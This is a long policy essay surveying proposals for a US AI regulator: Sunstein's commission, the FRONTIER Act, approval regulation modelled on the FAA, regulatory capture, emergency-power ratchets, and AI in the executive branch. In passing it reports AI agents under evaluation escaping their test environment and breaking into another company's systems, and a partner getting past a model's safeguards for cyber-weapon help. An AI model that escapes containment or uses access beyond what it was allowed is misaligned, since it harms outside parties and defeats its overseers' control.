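Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) proposes a body with mostly familiar powers. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, oversaw the review of federal regulations in the Obama White House. His commission would probably have five members, because a group deliberates more than a single administrator. It could investigate companies, demand regular reports, issue binding rules and impose civil penalties. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Existing law already lets agencies skip the public comment period when they have good cause, but Sunstein would rather have Congress grant the emergency power explicitly.

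Sunstein pairs most of these powers with a check. Courts would review penalties and rules under the Administrative Procedure Act, and "probably" emergency orders. The statute might require the commission to weigh costs against benefits when it makes rules, and to consult the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State in some cases. The commission might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions. Sunstein would prefer an independent commission but doubts that the Supreme Court would now allow one, so he suggests that the President could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though no one could enforce that promise. He calls the list tentative and is undecided on two of its largest questions, whether the commission should license AI models and whether AI companies should fund it.

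Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want an agency with a wider remit. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), they argue that Washington has built up a debt by stretching old laws over new technologies, much as programmers build up "technical debt" by taking shortcuts that make software harder to change later. AI companies train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on rented cloud computers and reach customers through search engines and app stores, and Congress never properly regulated any of those markets. So besides requiring safety testing and transparency, the new agency would promote competition and protect personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart reject an industry self-regulatory body as a substitute, because the financial one that supporters of the idea cite works under a federal agency.

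The most useful evidence for an AI regulator is how the government acts without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. That same month, the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than regulation under a statute.

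This answers a common objection, that creating an agency would give the state a new power over AI. The state already used such a power in June, without a public hearing or a standard written for AI models. The lag seen in the historical record has already begun, and a statute could shorten it by attaching procedures to what officials are doing anyway. But the argument supports a narrow agency better than the broad one Ramzanali and Lenhart want. An agency that also policed competition and data would have many powers that the government is not now improvising, and each would need its own check.

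In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, chose aviation as his model for AI regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that he had not asked for such regulation earlier because in 2023 and 2024 no one knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws to gather evidence for a better law later. Amodei thinks that evidence now exists, above all in the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model.

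Under Amodei's plan, qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The testers could be a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over an AI system, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and wants protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. He says the most powerful systems may eventually resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

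Self-interest is not a sufficient reason to dismiss Amodei. A company that has spent heavily on safety testing may gain from making its rivals do the same, but he is asking for a power that officials could use against his own products, as they had that month. The larger disagreement is over whether a developer should need permission to release a model. Amodei would let the government refuse release based on test results, while Sunstein is undecided about licensing.

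### How approval regulation would work

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator has judged the tests done on it. The company has to show that the product is safe, whereas an ordinary safety agency has to show that a product is dangerous before it can act. This gives the company a reason to run experiments it might otherwise skip and to share the results. *Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's process for new aircraft designs to AI in five steps.

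1. A developer that plans to train a model with more computation than a set threshold must apply to the regulator.
2. The developer describes the model, gives a training schedule and estimates how the model's abilities will grow. The regulator confirms that the agreed safety and security measures are in place and then authorizes training.
3. While the model trains under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements it must meet, in a document called the certification basis. The developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one.
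4. After training, the developer presents the results, and the regulator decides whether they satisfy every requirement.
5. If they do, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets out how the developer may release the model and what precautions must continue afterward.

One requirement might be that the model gives novices no serious help in making a pathogen. An experiment could test this by giving two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, letting only one group use the model, and comparing their results.

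The process starts before training because an unreleased model can already do damage. A thief can copy the weights, and the developer can use the model internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal use first among the obstacles to its scheme. But few companies can afford to train such models, and they all develop them in roughly the same way, so a small regulator could follow each one closely.

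### Where the drug model fits poorly

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if Congress simply copied it. They identified four points of weak fit, and *Certified Safe* at least partly answers each.

Regulators would first struggle to define the product. A pill sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the pill tested in the trial, but a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after testing. At some point these changes make it a different product, and there is no agreed way to tell when. The deployment card helps because it ties approval to stated conditions of use. The threshold that brings a model into the process is cruder. It is based on the amount of computation, which *Certified Safe* concedes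 may be a poor way to screen out safe models.

Carpenter and Ezell's second concern is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which people cannot assign probabilities to outcomes or even list them all. A drug trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and doctors know broadly what harm looks like. Someone testing a new AI model may not know which abilities to look for, so a clean result can mean that the model is safe or that the tester looked for the wrong ones. *Certified Safe* would have developers estimate a model's abilities at checkpoints during training, which would show early whether progress was becoming unpredictable. But it also says that two problems remain unsolved: how to write a complete list of requirements, and how to design experiments that reliably show a model meets them. Amodei's limit of four risks shortens the list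 but leaves out any other danger.

The harm can also spread to outsiders, even during testing. A bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, and a trial confines the danger to volunteers. But in July 2026, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though no one had told them to. *Certified Safe* is right to put security checks before training, and the incident suggests that the regulator would have to approve the testing arrangements too.

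Finally, responsibility for AI is divided. One manufacturer usually answers for a drug, but one company may train an AI model, a second adapt it and a third build it into a product. A regulator can manage this if the original developer keeps control of the weights and can cut off a customer who breaks the conditions. Once a developer publishes the weights, the deployment card does not bind anyone who downloads them and stays out of the regulator's reach.

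Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation. They expect governments to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing, which they think could overcome some of the problems. Approval regulation would then work if regulators could say which changes make a new product, if tests predicted how a model behaves in use, if developers could contain a model until its approval, and if one company remained answerable for it. *Certified Safe* takes a similar view. Its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluations, begin specifying when a model is ready for release, and get better at tracking large-scale computing, all in preparation for a later approval regime. The two works therefore differ more in optimism than in substance. Both imply that Congress should first create a regulator that can gather evidence, and give it a veto over releases only when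 the tests are reliable enough to justify one.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, roughly follows that order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. A developer would have to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks by the time of release, but would not need permission to release it. The government could intervene if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

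The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size. Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report serious safety incidents. Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government. The organization could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

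The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level outweighed by the model's expected benefits. This standard resembles Sunstein's cost-benefit duty, but it is hard to apply because a verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of more than 50 deaths, with little data on either.

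The bill attaches checks to each of its main powers.

| Power in the July bill | Checks on that power |
|---|---|
| Rules on safety frameworks, verifiers and modified models | Notice and comment. Officials may raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. |
| Licensing of verifiers | The government must find a verifier independent of the AI industry. The Government Accountability Office reports every year on the verification market. |
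| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day | The Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has opted in, must bring the case. |
| Emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | Written findings, expiry after 45 or 90 days, an expedited hearing, judicial review and reports to Congress. |

The emergency power is the most carefully designed. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a developer who lost could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

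Like the Hepburn Act of 1906, this section would make the government's order binding during a dispute, so a developer could not win just by delaying for four years as the railroads did. The emergency orders would lapse much sooner than rate orders under the Hepburn Act, which could stay in force for up to two years. The section would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The statute would then govern some of the pressure that officials now improvise, but perhaps not an action like the one in June, which rested on national security and export law.

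Some of the checks are weaker than they look. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who runs the program. The Senate would therefore have no confirmation vote to bargain with, whereas the joint committee's members had one when they vetted a new AEC chairman. Officials could raise the computing threshold but never lower it, which stops them from expanding their own reach. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover them. The summary describes a hearing and a route to court for a developer that objects to an order, but neither for people who think the Secretary should have issued one. Shippers were in a similar position when the railroads were winning in the 1890s.

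Two critical posts on the forum LessWrong identify further gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill omits the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially, but an employee who did so could still be fired. This omission is serious because earlier checks owed so much to insiders. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July text provides no budget or hiring authority for the new office, which would have 180 days to write its most important rules. Without staff, the office would pose little danger to anyone's liberty, but it would have to rely heavily on what the companies told it.

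Trahan's November revision addresses part of this with an office in the Commerce Department, and adds a power to issue corrective orders. Officials are likely to find it easier to order a fix than to shut down a model, and would probably do so more often and with less publicity. The limits on corrective orders therefore matter at least as much as those on the emergency power.

### The other bills

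Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer offered a second approach on November 19 with an outline of their SAFE AI Act, which would include an emergency stop power (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The limits a court could enforce will depend on the wording of the bill that follows. A separate House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

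Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It comes closer to approval regulation, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced system without taking part in a testing program at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. However, the bill does not set a score that a model must reach. The main check on the program is a sunset clause, which would end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it. None of the agencies in the historical cases had to justify its existence on a fixed date. The clause would force legislators to review the program, but it would not help a company or citizen whom officials treated unfairly in the second year.

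Trahan has also proposed a check that requires no agency. The CLAIM Act, a discussion draft that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) released in October, would let victims like Hugging Face sue a developer whose AI system injures them through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Courts would presume that the system had the state of mind a person would have had, so the developer could not avoid liability by arguing that software has no intentions.

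Outside groups want Congress to go further than the FRONTIER Act. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Under the July bill, developers write their own frameworks and the government sets minimum requirements for them. One of the signers was Common Cause, which had attacked the joint committee's closeness to the nuclear industry 50 years earlier.

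None of these proposals has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and September 17, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

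## The case that the record warns against such a regulator

Many opponents of a federal AI agency agree with its supporters that the history of earlier regulators applies to AI, but they emphasize different parts of that history. They expect the largest AI companies to use the agency to their own advantage. They also expect emergency powers to outlast the emergency, and officials to use those powers against companies they dislike. Their best examples come from the airlines, the two world wars and the Nixon White House.

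### Capture and the airlines

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it, because the state can give them things a market won't: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products, and fixed prices. Many economists had previously treated regulation as a sometimes clumsy attempt to protect the public.

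The mechanism depends on who has a reason to pay attention. Suppose a rule adds $5 a year to the bills of 20 million customers and splits the resulting $100 million equally among five companies. Each company's $20 million is ample reason to hire lobbyists, support candidates and attend every hearing. No customer will spend a day fighting over $5, and few will hear of the rule. An official who sides with the companies therefore gains a lot of support and loses few votes. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, added in 1976 that officials still want some of the customers' votes, so an industry rarely gets everything it asks for.

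One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares from 1938. Opponents of AI regulation still cite it. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, claims that the board approved no new trunk carriers (major national airlines) in 40 years.

*How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) confirms that the board effectively ruled out any new national airline after 1938. The board licensed some small carriers to serve minor cities but kept most of them off the trunk airlines' routes, and in 1978 they still carried less than 10 percent of domestic traffic. Passenger numbers grew by about 14 to 16 percent a year over those four decades, while mergers reduced the number of trunk airlines from 16 to 11. By 1958, one or two airlines held at least 90 percent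 of the traffic on 80 of the 100 largest routes.

Even an established airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival, and the board disallowed most discounts. The Cato Institute's *Airline Deregulation* describes elaborate hearings on nearly every request, often with predictable outcomes. This is a problem for advocates of an AI agency who rely on hearings and written records, because these can show that an agency followed the law without showing whom the law helped.

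Fares within California offer a comparison because the board had no authority over flights that stayed within one state. Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* reports that in 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles on Pacific Southwest Airlines. Flying 399 miles from Boston to Washington on an airline the board regulated cost $41.67. Investigators for Senator Edward Kennedy found that the two routes had similar traffic and that weather added no costs. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of a gap that ran to $20 or $30 on most routes. Much of the rest arose because Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a type of plane where American Airlines put 121, and filled more of them.

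Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and for years they flew planes that were barely half full. Passengers overpaid, but much of the money went into the extra flights instead of profits, so the board was more successful at protecting the airlines from newcomers than at enriching them.

### What counts as evidence of capture

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that scholars allege capture too easily, often on no more evidence than a decision that pleased an industry. They say anyone alleging capture should establish what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

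The airline case easily meets the first two requirements. The third is harder to meet, because the board hardly needed corrupting. According to Borenstein and Rose, airline executives and policymakers both wanted protection from "destructive competition" in the 1930s, and the industry got it written into the 1938 act. Congress also told the board to promote aviation. The airlines won in the statute, before the board had decided anything, as Stigler's theory would suggest. The AEC's duty to encourage nuclear power did similar damage. So a legislator who fears capture should look first at the goals a bill gives the agency. CAISI, the government's small AI testing center, already has a promotional duty, since it must guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

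Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture so severe that the public would be better off without the agency from influence that makes an agency worse but still worth having. The CAB's capture was of the first kind, and its own members helped to close it. In 1977 President Carter appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist, as chairman. Kahn's board, on which Bailey served, asked airlines to show why they should not sell up to 35 percent of their seats at off-peak discounts, and invited any carrier to serve neglected airports. The major airlines and their unions opposed reform, but Congress passed it in 1978. This ended what the Library of Congress (2022) describes as four decades of control over the commercial route network, and the board closed by January 1985. Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30 percent lower than they would have been under the board's old formula.

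Individual officials have also stood up to companies. Frances Kelsey, a new medical reviewer at the FDA, kept asking thalidomide's manufacturer for better evidence in 1960 and 1961 despite repeated pressure to approve the drug, which is why most of its victims were outside the United States. Stigler's theory explains little about officials like Kelsey. These cases are evidence that capture is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that someone will intervene in time, because Kelsey's refusal took months and passengers waited 40 years for Kahn.

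The lesson also depends on what an agency controls. Congress abolished the CAB's power over fares and routes but left the FAA's power over safety intact, and Borenstein and Rose find little sign that this economic deregulation affected safety. None of the main AI proposals would set prices. But approval regulation would control entry, which would give an established company a reason to lobby for tests that its own models pass and a newcomer's fail.

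### A new industry becomes an interest group

Callander (2025), a political economist at Stanford, argues in *Regulating AI* that policymakers can't know what rules a new technology needs until people use it widely, because most harms appear only in use. But wide use also gives the industry money for campaigns, employees who vote and customers who like the product, and it can spread these across enough districts to have political influence. By the time policymakers know which rule would be best, the industry may be strong enough to block it. Callander points to the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

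The early companies can also use their influence against later ones, for example by lobbying for technical standards that favor their own way of building AI. Newcomers who foresee this will copy the early companies' approach to protect themselves, and nobody will explore the alternatives. An industry can lock in the direction of a technology this way without breaking any law.

Critics of regulation could use every step of this model, but Callander draws the opposite conclusion. One of his remedies is a dedicated AI agency, created early, which would be harder for the industry to pressure than a legislature. He asks how the finance industry would look now if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s rather than after. He concedes that companies might capture the agency, and he also suggests dividing the industry so that the firms with the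 most money are not the ones that employ the most people and have the most popular message.

Callander does not dwell on a drawback of his remedy. An agency created before anyone knows the right rules needs a broad delegation to write them later, and the 1938 act shows how an industry can benefit from writing the terms of such a delegation. But waiting until Congress can write a narrower statute gives the industry time to grow. His argument favors starting early with powers to inspect and gather information, which are useful even before anyone knows what to forbid.

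### David Sacks and the November plan

The most prominent accusation of capture in the AI debate came at the end of November 2026, after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that goes beyond the testing plan Amodei published in June. The law would require developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. It would also limit how fast they could use AI to build better AI. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as releases.

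David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", mainly on economic grounds. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. The arithmetic partly supports him. A $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a company with $50 million in sales, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion.

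Whether this would happen depends on whom a law covers. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and they can afford one. Sacks had a stronger complaint in October about a different draft, which he said Anthropic had written. That draft would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold covers more companies each year as computing gets cheaper, unless officials can raise it, as they could under the FRONTIER Act. But exempting small models also carries risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and modify.

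Sacks also objects to the people who would evaluate the models. In September he wrote that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds in a column that Amodei asked for audits in an earlier essay but did not mention product liability. A startup pays for an audit whether or not its product hurts anyone, while its liability grows with the harm the product does. Erickson's criticism is fair, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would supply some of the missing liability.

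Sacks has identified a motive for capture but not a case of it by the standard that Carpenter and Moss propose, because no agency yet exists whose policy could have moved away from the public interest. The plan's compulsory wait would also hurt Anthropic when it has just built a stronger model, though the wait could benefit Anthropic if it slowed a challenger more. Congress can reduce that uncertainty by writing a bill that requires rising thresholds and evaluators with no financial tie to any developer.

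### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs explained why American government grew so much in the twentieth century. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and officials take new powers. They often prefer commands to taxes because the costs of commands are harder to see. When the crisis ends, officials give up many of these powers but not all, so government shrinks from its peak but stays larger than it was before. The next crisis starts from that higher level. Higgs called this pattern a ratchet.

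In Higgs's account of the ratchet effect, new government powers persist partly because agencies and the people who benefit from them defend what they have gained, and because courts that upheld a power once can cite their own decision the next time. He puts the most weight on ideological change, as people who have lived under a new power come to see it as normal.

Two examples come from the First World War. The federal government took over the railroads in December 1917 and returned them in March 1920, but Congress then gave the ICC powers it had not had before the war, over minimum rates, mergers and the building of new lines. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 also remained in force after the war, and Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the country in March 1933, in peacetime.

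Statistical studies give the theory mixed support. In a 1985 comparison of several great powers, the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson found that world-scale wars raised government spending permanently, while smaller wars had much weaker effects. The ratchet in federal spending after the Second World War was modest. Spending rose from about 10 percent of national output in 1940 to more than 40 percent in 1944, then fell below 12 percent by 1948. Higgs would answer that budgets are the wrong measure, because a government can gain a lot of authority for little money. He is right, especially about AI, where an order to withdraw a model costs the government almost nothing. But authority is much harder to measure than spending, so the theory is difficult to test in the form that matters most.

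Some powers do go away completely. The Office of Price Administration, which had capped the prices of most consumer goods during the Second World War, closed in 1947. The CAB is gone, and Congress abolished the ICC in 1995. Bailey describes the end of airline regulation as part of a wave that also reached trucking, railroads, telecommunications, banking and natural gas. In the airline case, economists had measured what regulation cost, and a senator could gain credit for ending it. A secret or rarely used power is harder to end because few people know how it harms them. A sunset clause helps because the power expires unless Congress acts to keep it.

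The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have started something like a ratchet. Legislators wrote export law for goods and technical data, and lawyers still disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The negotiations that ended the restriction did not settle that question. Officials now know that the tactic works, and they can try it again without a new law.

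### The power to punish

Politicians can also use a regulator to punish a company that must repeatedly ask it for permission. In September 1972, while *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides on tape that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licenses. Within months, groups that included some of his allies challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company spent heavily to defeat them. Approval regulation would put AI developers in a similar position every time they finished a model.

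Londoño (2026) makes the libertarian version of this argument for the Cato Institute in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* He observes that policymakers have hurried to restrain frontier developers while the government's power to punish those companies has few clear limits, and he considers limits on that power equally urgent. He is particularly concerned about constitutionally protected expression. Hundreds of millions of people get information and writing help from a few companies' models, so a government that can punish those companies at will can also pressure them over what their models write.

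The events of 2026 make this worry more than hypothetical. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict military uses of its models, including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction against the government. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) treats the export-control action in June as a case of arbitrary power.

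The facts behind the June action remain in dispute. According to Small Wars Journal, the government said a trusted partner had gotten past the model's safeguards and obtained help with a cyber weapon. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow, that regulators already knew of it and that competing models shared it. No independent body had the standing to decide who was right. The journal, drawing on the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, concludes that the United States now has a "kill switch" for frontier AI and no doctrine for when to use it.

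Advocates of a regulator read the same events as support for a statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* argues that without a statute, the government can control AI companies only through "ad hoc legal contortions". Writers with quite different politics describe the result similarly. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, finds that Trump's June order on AI rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) both call the supposedly voluntary testing program a licensing system in practice.

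Even at Cato, opposition to regulation is not absolute. In July, *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) suggested that the administration's informal methods might be worse than an "FDA for AI". In October, *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026) accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it replaced the states' separate laws. The left-leaning Center for American Progress would pair any power to restrict a model with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Both camps want the government to act under published rules, which leaves room for agreement.

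But a statute protects companies from misuse only if it replaces the improvised powers. If Congress creates an AI agency and leaves export controls and supply chain labels as they are, an official who wants to punish a developer will have one more tool and can choose whichever has the weakest checks. The FRONTIER Act would close only part of this gap, since an official could perhaps still avoid its limits by citing national security. The critics' argument therefore supports limiting existing powers in the same bill more strongly than it supports having no bill.

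### Koonin's case against controlling development

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary of energy, opposes broad regulation on grounds of feasibility rather than abuse of power. He thinks governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, medicine or policing. But he doubts that they can control the development of more capable models, because the methods that worked for earlier dangerous technologies depended on conditions that AI lacks.

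The first condition is that inspectors have something to find. A nuclear weapons program needs enrichment plants, rare materials and tests that instruments can detect from far away. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect, because a data center that trains a model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He adds that countries tend to break agreements that reduce their wealth or military strength, and that few voters will support restraint for long when AI is improving medicine and raising productivity. Strict rules would slow the countries that obeyed them and leave the others free, which he calls "strategic abdication".

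His argument about detection is weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to build a capable system, and they may be enough for a modest one. But the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act would be companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI, and spending on that scale is hard to hide. His description is closer to the problem a regulator would face some time after a new ability first appears, once cheaper models have it too.

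Koonin's case also leaves out harm caused by domestic companies. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July came from an American developer. A domestic regulator could have required a more secure test without controlling any laboratory in China. Shippers in the 1890s and the patients who took Massengill's medicine also suffered because no official had the power to stop the American companies that harmed them.

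Koonin accepts more oversight than his title suggests. He would require American developers to record their models' abilities, test results and accidents, and to open those records to a government body. He also sees merit in examiners who could demand fixes before a problem became a crisis. But he opposes requiring approval before release, and warns that even record-keeping can become "compliance theater". Much of the July FRONTIER Act would fit within those limits, though its emergency orders to suspend a model probably would not.

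## The case that AI removes the conditions earlier checks relied on

Koonin doubts that governments can control AI, while other writers worry more about what governments will do with it. An AI regulator would belong to an executive branch that is adopting the technology itself. These writers argue that much of the past restraint on that branch was unintended, and arose because presidents and agency heads had to work through huge numbers of people, who were slow, hard to watch and sometimes principled. If software can do those people's jobs, the government could become less restrained even if Congress copied every statute that restrained the earlier agencies.

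### Out of the corridor on either side

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that matches or beats 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They argue that AGI could push a free society toward a despotic state that monitors everyone, or toward a state too weak to govern. They look for these effects in individual decisions, in the structure of agencies and in the ways voters steer the government.

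AI could make individual decisions cheaper, faster and often fairer. Bullock and colleagues give the example of the Internal Revenue Service, which audits claimants of a tax credit for low-paid workers at a high rate, partly because a crude automated system can handle their simple returns. Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could ignore trivial discrepancies and also examine the complicated returns of the rich. But no one can punish a model in the sense that an agency can discipline an official who abuses the job. A model that many agencies share can also repeat the same mistake in all of them, whereas one official's bad judgment affects one caseload.

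*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) recounts that by 2002 researchers had observed civil servants ceding their discretion to IT systems. This happened mainly in routine work, but AGI could extend it to work that requires judgment. Bullock and colleagues imagine an agency consisting of one vast system that runs as many copies of itself as it needs. They suggest that the greatest danger of such an agency may be centralization, because a few people would control all its decisions.

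Keeping good records may not solve this. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) argues that procedures meant to make AI-assisted administration easier to review can also help a later administration manipulate it. Officials who want to get around a rule benefit from knowing how it works. This is a problem because the main American remedy since the railroad cases has been to make agencies explain themselves on a record.

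AI might give voters a stronger voice. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", models of individual citizens' political preferences that could one day stand in for them on questions they have no time to study. Officials could learn far more about what people want from accurate twins than from an election. However, anyone who could tamper with the twins could distort what the public seemed to want, and people who left politics to a proxy might stop taking part. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory relies on an alert public to keep the state in check, so losing that participation would be serious.

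AI could make a state both overbearing and helpless, because its main effect is to make it easier to take actions that others then have to respond to. The state takes such actions when it investigates people or instructs its own staff. Citizens do so when they file a claim, a lawsuit or a comment on a rule, and the law often requires officials to deal with each one.

There is already some evidence of the helpless side. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases in which officials or credible outsiders linked a surge in demand for a government service to AI. (This Hammond is Lewis; Bullock's coauthor is Samuel.) Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. The study cannot show that AI caused the surges, because it relies on what officials and others believed.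 The researchers also expect governments to cope with most of the surges.

The ways of coping have drawbacks, though. Fees are quick to introduce but keep some people out, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after receiving many written by AI. That would protect the agencies by weakening a check on them. An agency could instead use AI to answer the requests, but this would move more decisions into the centralized systems that worry Bullock and colleagues, so being overwhelmed could lead a state to become overbearing.

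### One president and three million employees

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, makes a narrower argument that does not depend on AGI. He thinks the real limit on presidents has always been practical. The executive branch has nearly three million employees in about 400 agencies. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". Civil servants can stall or misread an instruction, and often they don't know what the president wants. A president has time for perhaps 30 major issues, and officials settle the rest.

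The "unitary executive" theory holds that the president must control all executive power. Lawyers have argued about it for two centuries, mostly over whether it lets the president fire any official. Rozenshtein thinks AI could provide the control that firing people never did. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to clear their memos and decisions with the model, which would compare them with what the president would probably want. Aides would show the president a sample of the results and correct the model when it was wrong. Officials could then be held to a predicted presidential view on matters the president had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit or an organic food label.

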